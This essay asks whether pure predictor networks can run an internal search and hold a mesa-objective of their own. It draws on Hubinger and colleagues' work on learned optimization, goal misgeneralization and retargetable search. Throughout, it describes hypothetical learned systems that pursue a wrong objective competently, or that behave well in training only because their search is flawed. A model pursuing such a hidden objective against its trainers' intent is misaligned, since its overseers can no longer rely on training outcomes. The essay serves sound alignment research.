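# Can a Network That Never Acts Have a Goal of Its Own? Internal Search as Grounds for Attributing a Mesa-Objective

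## What a mesa-objective is, and what it means for a network not to act

A mesa-objective is a goal that belongs to a trained neural network itself, as distinct from the goal its programmers used to train it. *Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk et al., 2019) introduced the term and proposed that a network has such a goal when it runs its own search, in which it considers several candidates, scores them, and picks one that scores well. The paper's examples are mostly systems that act, such as game players and cleaning robots, but many networks only label pictures or estimate the next word of a text. Whether a network like that can have a goal of its own, and carry a wrong one into new conditions, depends a good deal on what counts as a goal.

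### Training, predictors and agents

A neural network is a large formula with adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (Hanada, 2026) introduces the idea with a network that sorts pictures of cats and dogs. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels amounts to 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and the network has to turn them into one answer, 0 for a dog or 1 for a cat. People label the pictures beforehand, and a loss function measures how far the network's answers are from the labels. Under squared error, an output of 0.7 for a cat gives a loss of (1 − 0.7)² = 0.09, and an output of 0.9 gives only 0.01. Training lowers the average loss, usually by gradient descent, which repeatedly calculates what small change to each weight would reduce the loss and makes those changes. The programmers then test the network on pictures they held back, because a network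 that had merely memorized its training pictures would do perfectly on those and could still fail on new ones. If the later pictures differ in kind from the training pictures, such as cartoons after training on photographs, researchers call the change distribution shift.

Such a classifier is a predictor, a network that learns to match given answers and whose outputs don't change its training data. Calling a cat a dog raises the loss, but it doesn't change the next picture. A next-word model is also a predictor, since its given answers are the words that follow in some existing text, and a bad guess doesn't alter the text. In contrast, a game player trained by reinforcement learning chooses moves that change the state of the game, and its reward depends on where those moves have led. Its moves also affect the data it learns from, so a player that always turns left gathers experience only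 of what lies on the left.

Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) build a safety proposal on this difference in *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*. They separate honest prediction, which includes predicting what agents will do, from making predictions in order to influence outcomes. To get only honest prediction, they want training to depend only on a fixed dataset and a prior (the probabilities assumed before seeing any data). What happens after someone uses a prediction must not affect that training run, and their rule even forbids using errors measured after deployment to choose among saved versions of the network. A published forecast can still move a market, but the network that made it remains a predictor as long as nothing in training rewards moving the market. Most chatbots are mixed cases because companies start with a next-word model and train it further on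 human ratings of its answers, which Bengio and colleagues regard as rewarding outputs for their effects on the raters.

"Agent" is harder to define. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) treats classifiers and pre-trained language models as not goal-directed because they do not act to push their environment toward a preferred state. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) proposes that an agent is a system that would adapt its policy, its rule for choosing what to do, if its actions influenced the world in a different way. A thermostat fails this test because it would keep switching as before if the heater were rewired to cool the room. The thermostat together with its designers passes, because designers who knew about the rewired heater would have built something else. The paper draws a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning. It counts the training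 process as the agent, but generally not the finished policy, because a policy whose weights no longer change will not in general adapt. By this standard, even a network that acts may not be an agent.

### Candidates, score, selection

Hubinger and colleagues define an optimizer by what happens inside it. A system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of possible outputs, policies, plans or strategies for elements that score high on an objective function it represents explicitly. The definition requires candidates, a score, and a selection that depends on the score.

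Route-planning software seems to have all of them. *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* quotes Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, on Google Maps. As Karnofsky understands it, the software considers several possible routes, scores each on factors such as distance and likely traffic, and displays the best one. It never travels anywhere. Karnofsky argued that Google Maps has no "utility" that it seeks to maximize, but on the 2019 definition it is at least arguably an optimizer. It is not a mesa-optimizer, because people wrote its search by hand and the term applies only when training produced the search.

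Identifying an objective inside a network requires working out both what the score measures and how the network uses it to select candidates. On the podcast AXRP, the host Daniel Filan asked Evan Hubinger about a hypothetical, badly written maze program that stores the length of a path under the name "my_utility" and picks the candidate with the lowest value. Hubinger answered that the program's objective is the negative of what the variable name suggests, since it finds short paths.

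### Three objectives

Training is itself an optimizer in this sense. Its candidates are settings of the weights and its score is the loss or the reward. Hubinger and colleagues call the training process the base optimizer and its criterion the base objective. If the network that comes out of training also runs a search, the network is a mesa-optimizer ("mesa" being their opposite of "meta"), and the criterion its search uses is the mesa-objective. They mean the network as a whole, and they warn against picturing a little agent lodged somewhere inside it. Nobody writes the mesa-objective down; it is whatever criterion happened to give good results in training. Two formulas summarize how it relates to the base objective:

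$$\theta^* = \arg\max_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{base}}(\pi_\theta)\big), \qquad \pi_\theta = \arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}\big(O_{\text{mesa}}(\pi \mid \theta)\big)$$

Here θ is the weights, π_θ is the policy of a network with those weights, and 𝔼 is an average over situations. For a predictor, O_base is the negative of the loss, and the policy is the rule that maps each input to an output. The formula for π_θ idealizes the network as searching perfectly. The formula for θ* contains the policy but not O_mesa. Training scores outputs, so two networks with identical outputs on the training data get the same score even if their mesa-objectives differ.

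The behavioral objective is the objective that a system's outputs appear to serve, regardless of what happens inside it. Hubinger and colleagues define it a little more formally as the one that perfect inverse reinforcement learning, a method for inferring a reward from behavior, would recover. Behavioral objectives are easy to attribute. We can credit even a bottle cap with the objective of behaving like a bottle cap. OpenAI Five, which plays the video game Dota 2, clearly plays to win, so winning is its behavioral objective. But Hubinger guessed on AXRP that it consists largely of heuristics, rules of thumb with little search behind them. If he is right, it has no very coherent mesa-objective.

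### Search without action

The definition of an optimizer does not require action. Hubinger and colleagues state that whether a system is an optimizer depends on its internal structure, on the algorithm it physically runs, and not on its input-output behavior. The bottle cap is not an optimizer because it runs no search, and the searching was done by the human who designed it. Similarly, training optimizes an image classifier for low error, but classifiers "are not, in general, themselves performing optimization". The words "in general" leave room for exceptions. Hubinger and colleagues base this judgment on the absence of an optimization algorithm, not on the classifier's lack of a world to act on. Their examples of networks that do search come from reinforcement learning, such as TreeQN, which plans by looking through a tree of possible future states. But they add that optimization "might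 in principle take place in any sufficiently expressive learned system".

Other passages in Hubinger and colleagues' paper tie mesa-optimization more closely to action. There they expect a mesa-optimizer's behavior to look more like coherent attempts to move the world in a particular direction, which is an odd thing to expect of a classifier. In a footnote, they write that the underlying worry is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They think it reasonable to assume that search provides enough structure to expect coherent objectives, but concede that "it is unclear both whether search is necessary and whether it is sufficient". A predictor could therefore search and still have nothing that deserves to be called a goal if search is not sufficient, and a bundle of heuristics could have a goal without searching if search is not necessary. They also admit that "optimizer" has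 no general and precise definition. This made it hard to tell whether a particular model was an optimizer, given how poorly anyone could interpret the inside of a network in 2019.

On AXRP, Hubinger defended the inside view by arguing that a network that searches by some criterion and one that runs on heuristics could give the same outputs throughout training, yet may do quite different things on new inputs. He also wanted to be able to ask how likely training is to produce an optimizer, which is hard to ask if an optimizer is defined only by its behavior. Training might favor search, for example, because search is a short program that copes with varied inputs.

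Bengio and colleagues propose a predictor that gets no reward for consequences, but they still list an inner optimizer emerging in its weights as one of the objections they have to answer. They argue that a dangerous inner optimizer would need a coordinated pattern of wrong predictions across many queries, and that such patterns are rare among the networks training could produce. They do not argue that a fixed dataset prevents internal search.

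### Wrong goal or lost skill

*2-D Robustness*, a short note that grew out of the work on the 2019 paper, distinguishes two ways a network can fail under distribution shift. It may break, which is a capability failure, or it may keep working competently toward an objective other than the base objective, which researchers now call goal misgeneralization. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes an agent that learned to reach a coin at a fixed place. When the coin is somewhere else, the agent may avoid every obstacle on its way to the wrong position.

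The distinction matters in practice. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers a planner with learned models of reward and of how the world changes. A better world model should make the planner less clumsy in new conditions. But if the reward model is systematically biased, a better world model could also do harm, because the planner would pursue the wrong goal more competently.

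Neither kind of failure requires an agent. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) defines goal misgeneralization for any learned function. It occurs when, in the test setting, the model has the capabilities that the intended goal requires but behaves inconsistently with that goal and consistently with some other goal. The definition explicitly does not require the model to represent a goal internally. Goal misgeneralization therefore concerns behavioral objectives, and a mesa-objective is one possible cause of it. The two kinds of failure are harder to tell apart in classifiers. In the comments under *2-D Robustness*, one reader gave an image classifier as an example of pure capability failure, since it contains no mesa-optimizer. Another asked why its mistakes should not count as a failure of objective, if the objective is to classify pandas accurately.

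### The red-door maze

Two toy examples from Hubinger and colleagues combine into a test case with no action. In one, a learned algorithm receives a maze and must output a path from start to finish. In the other, a reinforcement-learning agent is trained in mazes where every door happens to be red, so "reach a door" and "reach something red" earn the same reward. The combined case is a network that receives a picture of a maze and outputs a path as a list of squares. It is trained on pictures labeled with the correct path, and in all of them the exit is a red door. The network is a predictor because it never moves through a maze, and the path it gives for one picture has no influence on the next picture.

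Suppose this network finds its answer by search: some part of the computation scores candidate paths, and the network outputs the path with the best score. The score might measure whether a path ends at the exit or whether it ends at something red. Strictly, the base objective is agreement with the path attached to the picture, which is different from both. On the training pictures, both scores lead to that path every time, so the loss is the same whichever score the network uses.

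Then the doors turn blue.

| Picture | "Find the exit" outputs | "Find red" outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Red door at the exit, as in training | The path to the door | The path to the door |
| Blue door at the exit, red box in a dead end | The path to the door | The path to the box |
| Blue door at the exit, nothing red anywhere | The path to the door | Any path at all, since every path scores the same |

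The path to the red box is a clear case of goal misgeneralization. It begins at the start, follows the corridors and crosses no wall, so the network can still solve mazes but picks the wrong target. A path that ran straight through walls would be a capability failure. Hubinger gave a similar example on AXRP, in which the small training mazes have a green arrow at the end and the capability failure is that later mazes are too big for the network to solve. The picture with nothing red in it is harder to classify. The network still has its criterion but can't use it to choose between paths, and the arbitrary path that results could easily be mistaken for a capability failure.

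A network could also produce a path to the red box without searching. It could follow a fixed rule, such as filling in every dead end with nothing red in it until a single corridor remains, without comparing one path with another. "Find red" would then be its behavioral objective, but on the 2019 definition it would have no mesa-objective. Because the output is the same path in both cases, researchers who train real networks on mazes also have to look inside them to tell whether they search.

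## The case that search is enough

Suppose the maze network from the red-door example finds its paths by search and scores each path by whether it ends at something red. On one view, this is enough to show that the network has an objective of its own, and that the objective is the wrong one. The argument has four steps.

1. A network that searches outputs the candidate that its score ranks highest. That score is its mesa-objective.
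2. Training compares the network's outputs with the given answers, and only on the training data. It doesn't inspect the score.
3. Many different scores select the same outputs on the training data.
4. So the network may have learned a score that selects wrong outputs on other data.

None of the steps requires the network to act. The output could be a move in a game, but it could also be a label, a path on a picture of a maze or the next word of a text.

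For a predictor, we can write the two-level formula of Hubinger and colleagues as

$$\theta^* = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{(q,a)\sim D}\big[L(\pi_\theta(q),\, a)\big], \qquad \pi_\theta(q) = \arg\max_{c\,\in\,C(q)}\ S_\theta(c, q)$$

Here D is the training data, q is a question such as a picture of a maze, a is the given answer, and L is the loss. C(q) is the set of candidates the network considers, and S_θ is its learned score, which was O_mesa in the general version. Training still affects the score only through the outputs, apart from coarse pressures on the weights such as a penalty on large ones. After training, the network gets a new picture with no answer attached and computes only the second line. This is why Hubinger and colleagues expect a mesa-optimizer's outputs under distribution shift to follow the mesa-objective more reliably than the base objective.

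### Why the score would count as an objective

The argument depends most on its first step, since a critic could accept that the network has a score and still refuse to call it a goal. On AXRP, Hubinger defended this step by pointing to the amount of selection involved. He argued that if a network looks through a large space of possibilities and selects by some criterion, the criterion "has become an objective of sorts". Hubinger and colleagues measure such selection in bits, where each bit halves the space of candidates. Picking one path out of 1,024 takes 10 bits, and picking one out of about a million takes 20.

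With that much selection, we can use the score to predict the network's output. If we know that a network outputs the path with the highest "find red" score, we can work out its answer for a maze it has never seen, including one with blue doors. A person's goals are useful in the same way, because if we know that someone wants to reach the station, we can tell which way she will probably turn in a strange town. A bottle cap's behavioral objective doesn't help us predict what the cap will do, because we can only infer that objective from the cap's behavior. If a goal is whatever explains and predicts choices among alternatives, a searching predictor has one as literally as a searching robot does.

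Ordinary classifiers are a problem for this defense. A classifier with 1,024 labels also finishes by picking the label with the highest number, which is 10 bits of selection, yet Hubinger and colleagues don't generally count classifiers as optimizers. Anyone who holds that search is enough therefore has to distinguish evaluating candidates from just assigning numbers to them, and the 2019 definition doesn't make that distinction clear.

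The argument's other weakness is that a network's objective may not be coherent. Later in the AXRP interview, Hubinger said he was fairly confident that models would end up containing search, but unsure how coherent their objectives would be. A network could use one score for some pictures and another for the rest. Hubinger discussed a similar case in people. He described someone who plans her year and then plans her moves in a game of Go as a single optimizer that optimizes for different things at different times. By that reasoning, the maze network would have an objective for each picture, but perhaps no single objective that we could expect to apply to new pictures.

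### How many scores fit the data

One reason training does not determine the score, according to Hubinger and colleagues, is that the data may not contain enough information. For example, if every exit in training is a red door, the data cannot distinguish a score for reaching exits from a score for reaching red doors.

The second is that training selects by output alone, which can leave the score undetermined even when the training data contains the information needed to settle it. Their example is an environment in which pressing a button always turns on a lamp ten seconds later, and nothing else turns it on. The reward is for the lamp, and the delay shows this because the reward arrives when the lamp lights, not when the button is pressed. But a network that maximizes button presses and one that maximizes lamplight will press the button equally often, so training does not favor either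 one. The same would apply to the maze predictor if its training pictures came with a text file explaining that the labels mark exits. If the file had no effect on the loss, it would do nothing to make the network learn "find the exit".

From this they infer that most mesa-optimizers that do well in training will have a wrong objective, because each score that fits the data gives another possible network and few of those scores are right. But they are counting possible networks, and training is not equally likely to find each one. As Hubinger said on AXRP, which network it finds depends on its inductive biases, meaning its tendency to favor some networks over others that fit the data equally well.

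There are some reasons to expect those leanings to favor wrong scores. A wrong score can be simpler to represent and take less computation to use. "Red" is easy to read off the pixels, whereas finding an exit may mean working out where the outer wall opens. Hubinger and colleagues compare this with evolution, which selects for spreading genes but gave people simpler aims such as avoiding pain. A child who cared only about spreading her genes would have to work out that stubbing a toe slightly lowers her chance of reproducing twenty years later. They also suggest that a score that depends on fewer other parts of the network could develop first, because gradient descent improves each part given what the other parts already do.

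More varied data should help, and Filan asked Hubinger on AXRP whether it would solve the problem. Hubinger answered that training often stops before the network fits every example, so a simple wrong score can survive even though some of the data contradict it. If one training maze in a thousand had a blue door, "find red" would still give the right path in the other 999.

A more deliberate remedy is adversarial training, which looks for examples on which the network fails and trains on those. Hubinger and colleagues point out that for every wrong score that is easier to reach than the right one, this would need an example on which the two disagree. If we measure ease by length in bits, a right score of k bits has up to 2^k − 1 shorter alternatives, which is 1,023 for 10 bits and over a million for 20. They conclude that distinguishing the right score from all the easier wrong ones gets exponentially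 harder as the right score gets more complex. That may overstate the number of examples needed, since a single picture with a blue door counts against every score that depends on red doors, but a person or an automatic procedure still has to come up with that example.

### When the inner search is imperfect

The second line of the formula assumes that the network always finds the candidate with the highest score. A real network has limited computation and may miss it. If it does, we can no longer infer the scoring function from the outputs, even on data where the possible scoring functions would give different answers.

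Hubinger and colleagues describe a mesa-optimizer that does well in training only because its search is flawed, and they call this suboptimality alignment. One of their examples is a cleaning robot whose objective is to minimize the amount of stuff in existence. It wrongly believes that the dirt it removes is destroyed, so it cleans the room well until it learns that the dirt still exists.

A predictor could have the same defect. Say the maze network's score favors paths to the largest red object, and every training maze contains a huge red poster that is too far from the start for the search to reach. The network then outputs the path to the red door and gets a low loss. In a maze where the poster is close enough to reach, it outputs the path to the poster. Extending the search without retraining would make it do the same in the old mazes, so improving the search would make its predictions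 worse.

The opposite mistake can occur when a network with the right score loses its way in a large maze and happens to stop at something red. An observer who saw only the path could credit it with the wrong goal. On AXRP, Hubinger dealt with imperfect optimizers partly by restricting the term "mesa-optimizer" to models in which we can find a relatively coherent search and objective. With that restriction, the first step of the argument still holds but applies to fewer networks. The other steps don't need a perfect search. Any combination of score and search that gives the right outputs can pass training, including combinations whose errors cancel out.

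### Why training might produce a search

All of this assumes that the predictor contains a search, but often it can work without one. Hubinger and colleagues note that simple rules are enough to play tic-tac-toe perfectly, so training need not produce anything more elaborate. They expect search to become useful when a network must handle many different situations, and they support this with a small mathematical model.

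Suppose there are N situations, each of which needs a completely different policy. Training has P bits of optimization power, where P is roughly proportional to the number of training steps, and it can use some of those bits to build a search. Let x be the number of bits of selection that the trained network applies to each situation when it runs, and let f(x) be the number of bits that training must use to build a network that can do this.

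That leaves P − f(x) bits for tuning fixed rules. Since no rule helps in more than one situation, training has to divide these bits among all N situations, and each gets (P − f(x))/N. The search doesn't have to be divided up, because the network can apply all of it to whichever situation it is in. Each situation therefore gets x more bits. If training picks the x that gives the largest total, then

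$$x^* = \arg\max_x\ \frac{P - f(x)}{N} + x, \qquad \text{subject to } P - f(x) \geq 0$$

Building more search is worthwhile until one more bit of it requires N bits of training. That point comes later when there are more situations.

To illustrate with made-up numbers, let f(x) = x² and P = 10,000. Setting the derivative, 1 − 2x/N, to zero gives x = N/2. But training can't use more than 10,000 bits, so x can't exceed 100. The last two columns also assume that the network can do at most 20 bits in the computation it has for one output.

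| Situations (N) | Best x | Total bits per situation | Total without search | Best x under a 20-bit limit | Total under that limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 1,002.5 | 1,000 | 5 | 1,002.5 |
| 100 | 50 | 125 | 100 | 20 | 116 |
| 400 | 100 (capped) | 100 | 25 | 20 | 44 |

Search adds almost nothing with 10 situations. With 400, the best design relies entirely on search, because the training budget would otherwise be divided among too many situations. The 20-bit limit matters for predictors because they often have a fixed amount of computation for each output. With that limit, the best amount of search stops growing at 20 bits, but search still raises the total for 400 situations from 25 to 44.

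Hubinger and colleagues introduce the model with reinforcement learning in mind, but nothing in the formula depends on rewards or actions. A "situation" could be a picture of a maze. However, the model relies on the assumption that each situation needs a completely different policy, which doesn't fit mazes well. Filling in dead ends works in a great many mazes, so training that improves this one rule improves the answers to all of them. The assumption probably fits image classifiers even less well, since a rule that detects edges is useful for almost any picture. The effective N may then be small however many pictures there are, and the model gives little reason to expect search.

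The model also assumes that training can add search a little at a time. Gradient descent works by small improvements, and Hubinger and colleagues warn that it may fail to reach a search algorithm if a large part of the algorithm has to be in place before any of it helps. We can add this to the illustration by requiring training to use 5,000 bits before it gets any search at all. With 100 situations, the best total with search then falls from 125 to 75, below the 100 available without it. With 400 situations, search still wins, with about 71 against 25. Diversity can therefore favor search without making it worthwhile in every varied task, and Hubinger and colleagues describe their own model as a toy with many questionable assumptions.

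### Predictors with a fixed amount of computation

Many predictors pass each input once through a fixed stack of layers, so they have to generate, score and select candidates within that pass. This changes the strength of the other pressures that Hubinger and colleagues discuss.

Pressure to compress pushes such a predictor toward search, as long as the search fits into the layers. Training tends to favor simple networks, and a search can be a short description of complicated behavior. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of a network trained on one long maze. If the route has 1,000 junctions with two choices each, memorizing the turns takes 1,000 bits, while a general path-finding program stays the same length however long the maze is. Training might therefore produce a general maze solver from a single maze. A classifier trained on random noise has nothing to compress. It is unclear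 whether a short program is simple in the sense that matters for training. On AXRP, Hubinger guessed that a search isn't very hard to write in a network's weights, but said he didn't know.

The need to predict people also pushes models of human text toward search. People compare options before they choose, so a network that predicts their choices may need a similar process, which it could reuse for its own outputs. This pressure doesn't apply to the maze predictor. Even in a language model, a search that only simulates someone's decision selects by that person's criterion. It would give the model its own mesa-objective only if the model also used a search to select its outputs.

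Limits on running time, by contrast, make search less likely. Search is slow because it has to look at several options, whereas a table of stored answers is fast but enormous. Hubinger and colleagues therefore expect a penalty on running time to favor heuristics worked out in advance. They also conjecture that neither the shallowest nor the smallest circuit that solves a problem can be a mesa-optimizer. A fixed number of layers is a somewhat different constraint. It rules out searches that take too long, but a search that fits takes no longer than a quick heuristic, since the network runs every layer in either case. Time pressure also makes any search that does arise more likely to use an easily computed proxy as its score, because working out the real objective takes computation too.

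A lack of memory between steps also makes search less likely. A recurrent network can carry partial results from one step to the next, but a predictor that starts afresh with each picture has to finish any search in a single pass. Next-word models are a partial exception because their earlier output becomes part of their input. They may spread a search over many words even if they can't complete it in one pass, but some of that search then takes place in the text, outside the network.

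Building search into a system by hand reduces the need for learned search. Ordinary predictors have no hard-coded search, so this reduction does not apply to them. Even in systems that have it, hard-coded search may not remove the problem of a wrong objective. Game programs such as AlphaZero run a search that people wrote, but they compare positions using values from a trained network. As Hubinger and colleagues concede, a learned model of the base objective is still underdetermined outside the training data. The last three steps of the argument therefore apply to any learned score, even when the search itself is hard-coded.

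Hubinger seems to have changed his view after 2019 of how computation affects whether a network learns to search. *Risks from Learned Optimization* argued that when developers use far more computation to train a network than to run it, training will generally do most of the optimizing and leave behind heuristics. On the AXRP podcast, he expected more computation at either stage to favor search. A network needs computation to run a search, and he argued that longer training can select more strongly for simple networks. He added that developers don't usually train for that long after a network has fitted its data.

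### What Hubinger and his co-authors later said about predictors

In the same 2021 interview, Filan asked whether avoiding reinforcement learning would avoid mesa-optimizers. Hubinger thought they were probably less likely in supervised learning, where a network learns from given answers, but he did not consider them "impossible or even unlikely". He imagined a next-word model that generates several possible continuations and evaluates each, as a writer might look for the best word. He was arguing that this would be useful for prediction, and he had no example of a trained model that did it.

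In *Conditioning Predictive Models*, Hubinger, Jermyn and colleagues (2023) proposed that large language models can be understood as predictive models of the world. They still expected a sufficiently capable predictor to do some optimization, and they rejected the idea that it could be a loose collection of heuristics, because predicting people should require more than that. They also thought that a model aiming at a proxy such as grammatical correctness would eventually lose out to one aiming at prediction itself, because it would predict less well.

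*Conditioning Predictive Models* nevertheless calls this the easiest known inner alignment problem among approaches that might be both safe and competitive. (Inner alignment means making the mesa-objective match the base objective.) The paper's main reason is that the right objective is unusually simple. A good next-word model must know a great deal about the world anyway, and once it does, "predict the next word" takes few additional bits to specify, far fewer than "satisfy human preferences". By the earlier count, an objective of 3 bits has at most 7 shorter rivals. This weakens the 2019 argument that some wrong objective will usually be simpler than the right one, but only for models that already know a lot about the world. It doesn't apply to the small maze network, for which "red" may well be simpler than "exit".

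Even a pure predictor needs some way of getting from its beliefs about the world to the data it expects to see, which the authors call its "camera", and the training data may not determine which camera it has. One camera might be whatever appears on certain websites between 2015 and 2022. Another might cover every process that could have produced the training data, including a simulation. Both can fit the same text and then give different predictions when, for example, no humans are left to collect the data. A predictor could therefore have accurate prediction as its objective and still predict the wrong thing, which is the fourth step of the argument again. The authors also worry that a predictor might search for an algorithm to solve part of its task, then find and run one with a harmful objective. The aim of predicting well would give it no reason to avoid this.

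In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (late 2025), Hubinger put the chance that pre-training (the initial training on next-word prediction) leads to catastrophic misalignment at 1–5%, down from his estimate of 5–10% at the start of 2024. He argued that training purely on prediction should produce "a predictor, not an agent", even in the limit, and that this had stayed true as models grew much larger. He was most concerned about reinforcement learning on long tasks that involve influencing the world.

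He changed his mind about how dangerous a predictor's objective is likely to be. That is compatible with the claim that a searching predictor has one, since "predict the next word" can itself be the criterion of a search. The success of larger models is some evidence that their objectives are harmless, because people have tried them on a huge range of inputs. But it is mostly evidence about their outputs, which don't determine what score any internal search uses to rank its options.

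## The case that the target must be a separate part of the search

On a stricter view, a network has an objective only if it represents the objective separately from the machinery that optimizes for it. If it does, someone who understood the network could replace the objective, and the same machinery would optimize for the new one.

The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist argued that the target must be a separate part of the search in a forum discussion of a 2022 result. Researchers had found that small transformers (the type of network behind today's language models) can fit a line to examples in their input by a computation that matches gradient descent on the squared error. One reader called this strong evidence that mesa-optimizers exist in practice, but nostalgebraist thought the networks didn't even meet the 2019 definition of one.

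### Gradient descent without a loss

The objection rests on the difference between a program that can compute the derivative of any function and a program that computes one fixed function, which happens to be the derivative of something. Take a line y = wx with a single adjustable weight w. A general gradient-descent program accepts any loss L and repeats the step

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\, L'(w)$$

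where η sets the size of the step. If the loss is ½(y − wx)², we can work out the derivative by hand, and the step becomes

$$w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(y - wx)\,x$$

A program that contains only this last formula performs gradient descent on squared error, but it contains no loss. With w = 1, x = 2, y = 5 and η = 0.1, it moves w to 1.6. Gradient descent on the absolute error |y − wx| would move w to 1.2, but the program has no place to enter a different loss, so someone would have to write a new formula. According to nostalgebraist, the transformers are like this program in that they implement "gradient descent on squared error" as one fixed routine, and similar layers for absolute error would be another fixed routine.

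The argument for requiring a separate target is that otherwise every program would count as an optimizer, and the word would mean nothing. For any program, we can make up a function that is highest when the program does exactly what it does, and then say that the program optimizes that function. In the same way, we could say that a bottle cap has the objective of behaving like a bottle cap.

That shows an optimizer needs some particular internal structure, but not that the structure has to be a replaceable target. A maze network that scores many paths and outputs the best one differs from most programs even if nobody can change how it scores them. The objection is much stronger against the regression networks, which may have no internal score.

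### How much may change

The post under discussion accepts that an optimizer should be a retargetable search, but leaves open what counts as retargeting. Suppose a transformer could do gradient descent on the absolute error, the squared error or the largest single error, depending on its prompt. Would that be enough? What if no prompt could switch the error measure, but changing one parameter inside the network could? And how much of a circuit can someone change before it is a new circuit? The post suggests that there may be no clear cutoff, as with the word "agent".

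In *The ground of optimization* (2020), Alex Flint calls a system retargetable if a microscopic change would make it optimize toward a different target. A robot that carries a vase to one spot is retargetable, because altering a few memory registers would make it carry the vase to another spot. A ball rolling to the bottom of a valley is not. A tree is in between, since giving it leaves of a different shape would require the same genetic change in all its cells.

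The forum's questions suggest three grades, which license different claims about a network:

| What it takes to change the target | Example in regression | What we can attribute |
|---|---|---|
| A different input | The prompt states which error to minimize | A flexible ability, and an objective for that prompt |
| A small internal edit | Changing one stored value moves the network from squared to absolute error | An objective that the network itself holds |
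| Rebuilding | Someone has to retrain or rewrite the layers | A description of what the routine achieves |

A network whose target can be changed only by editing its internals has a better claim to a goal of its own than the most flexible network, whose target comes from whoever writes the prompt. The first network keeps its target from one input to the next, and that target is still distinct from the rest of the search.

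Both kinds of switching can be misleading. A network might contain three fixed routines and a selector that picks one of them. It would switch between the three losses on demand, but nostalgebraist's objection would still apply to each routine. A fourth loss that was not used in training would be a better test.

Switching can also take more or less training. *Goal Misgeneralization* provisionally counts a model as capable of a task if tuning it to do the task is quick compared with training it from scratch. If training from scratch takes a million examples, a switch that takes 100 is closer to editing the model, and one that takes 500,000 is closer to rebuilding it.

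### Retargeting a search

In *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment* (2022), John Wentworth proposed using retargetability to make AI safer. He argued that with good enough tools for reading a network's internals, people could find its search process and its concept of what they want, then make that concept the search's target. In the red-door maze, they would find the network's representation of "exit" and make the search score paths by that instead of by "red". The network should then output the path to the blue door without further training. Wentworth argued that this would eliminate the inner alignment problem, although people would still have to choose a good target.

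He expects such searches because they have to solve subproblems. In *What's General-Purpose Search* (2022), posted as johnswentworth, he gives the example of a program looking for a route from Los Angeles to Seattle, which will also look for routes from Los Angeles to Sacramento or San Francisco. One search with a changeable destination can find all of these routes and is more compact than a separate search for each city. However, Ivan Vendrov replied that this adds to the pressure toward search only in recurrent networks, which can run the same computation repeatedly. The argument is therefore weaker for predictors that pass each input once through a fixed stack of layers.

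The AI researcher Rohin Shah doubted that changing the target would be enough. A network limited to 10^15 operations can't compare 10^100 plans. It might compare ten or a million, and then most of the work is coming up with those plans. If the maze network only generates paths to red objects, replacing "red" with "exit" in the score won't make it find a blue exit door.

Shah also pointed to A*, a standard path-finding algorithm that estimates the remaining distance to decide where to look next. He expected such estimates to be specific to the goal. Wentworth answered that many depend on the environment instead. If we ignore the walls of a maze, the shortest path is a straight line, so straight-line distance is a usable guide between any two points. Another commenter offered the chess program Stockfish as an example of the opposite. Its rules for judging positions and its tables of solved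 endgames are about winning, so they would be little help if someone gave it a goal about pawns.

A search can be redirected to a new target but be much worse at reaching it than it was at reaching the old one. Researchers would have to compare the network's competence before and after the change to find out how separate the target was from the rest of the search.

### Computing the answer or having learned it

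Beren Millidge draws a different distinction in *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization* (2022). A direct optimizer works out the best answer afresh for each problem. An amortised optimizer has learned from many solved problems to go straight from a problem to an answer, so the cost of the learning is spread over all its later uses. In the notation used earlier for the maze network, with f_θ for a learned mapping,

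$$\text{direct: } \pi(q) = \arg\max_{c\,\in\,C(q)} S(c, q) \qquad\quad \text{amortised: } \pi(q) = f_\theta(q)$$

In the amortised case, all the optimizing happens in training. A chess program that searches the tree of moves needs only the rules and a lot of computation, whereas an amortised player would have to train on millions of games. Millidge counts essentially all supervised learning as amortised. In his terms, a mesa-optimizer is a direct optimizer that amortised training has produced inside a network.

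He expects the two to behave differently under distribution shift. With enough computation, a direct optimizer can depart arbitrarily far from its past behavior, while an amortised one should mostly stay close to it. One commenter objected that we can describe any task, including acting like a superintelligence, as modeling a distribution. Being amortised would then not guarantee safety, and the only reassurance would come from how today's networks happen to generalize.

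A system can be a direct optimizer without having a separable target, and vice versa. Millidge mentions the regression result as a possible early example of a direct optimizer inside a network, while nostalgebraist denies that the same networks are optimizers. They could both be right about the facts, because the regression routine computes a fresh answer for each new set of examples, but nobody can give it another loss.

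Conversely, suppose we train a maze network on pictures labeled "find the exit" or "find red". It could learn a separate rule for filling in dead ends for each label. Changing the label would then change its target, even though it never compared two paths. Switching targets is therefore not, by itself, evidence of search.

Oliver Sourbut raised a related problem in a comment on Wentworth's post, which defines general-purpose search as a process that takes any of a broad range of goals and returns a plan that does well on it. He noted that this definition seems to include solving least-squares problems by matrix inversion. For the line y = wx, that method reduces to w = Σxy / Σx², which gives the best fit to any data in one calculation. He would call this method a powerful heuristic and reserve "search" for methods that weigh proposals.

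### Models that accept any target

Large language models sharpened the disagreement because they can work toward many goals that people describe in a prompt. In one forum thread, a participant argued that GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is not a mesa-optimizer for this reason. *Risks from Learned Optimization* speaks of "the" mesa-objective, which makes sense only if the objective stays fixed. The participant compared GPT-4 to gradient descent in general, which needs both a thing to improve and a loss. Only a particular training run, in which someone has already chosen the loss, has a base objective. On this view, GPT-4 has no objective until it gets a prompt.

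The opposing participant read the 2019 definition more simply, to mean that a system is an optimizer while it searches for something that meets an objective. GPT-4 also does other things, but so do people, and nobody concludes that people are never optimizers.

Under this position, a model can have a goal that lasts for one prompt. But the worry about wrong objectives under distribution shift is about goals that a model would carry into new situations, which this position doesn't establish. A lasting mesa-objective therefore needs both a target that is distinct from the search and something that keeps that target the same across situations.

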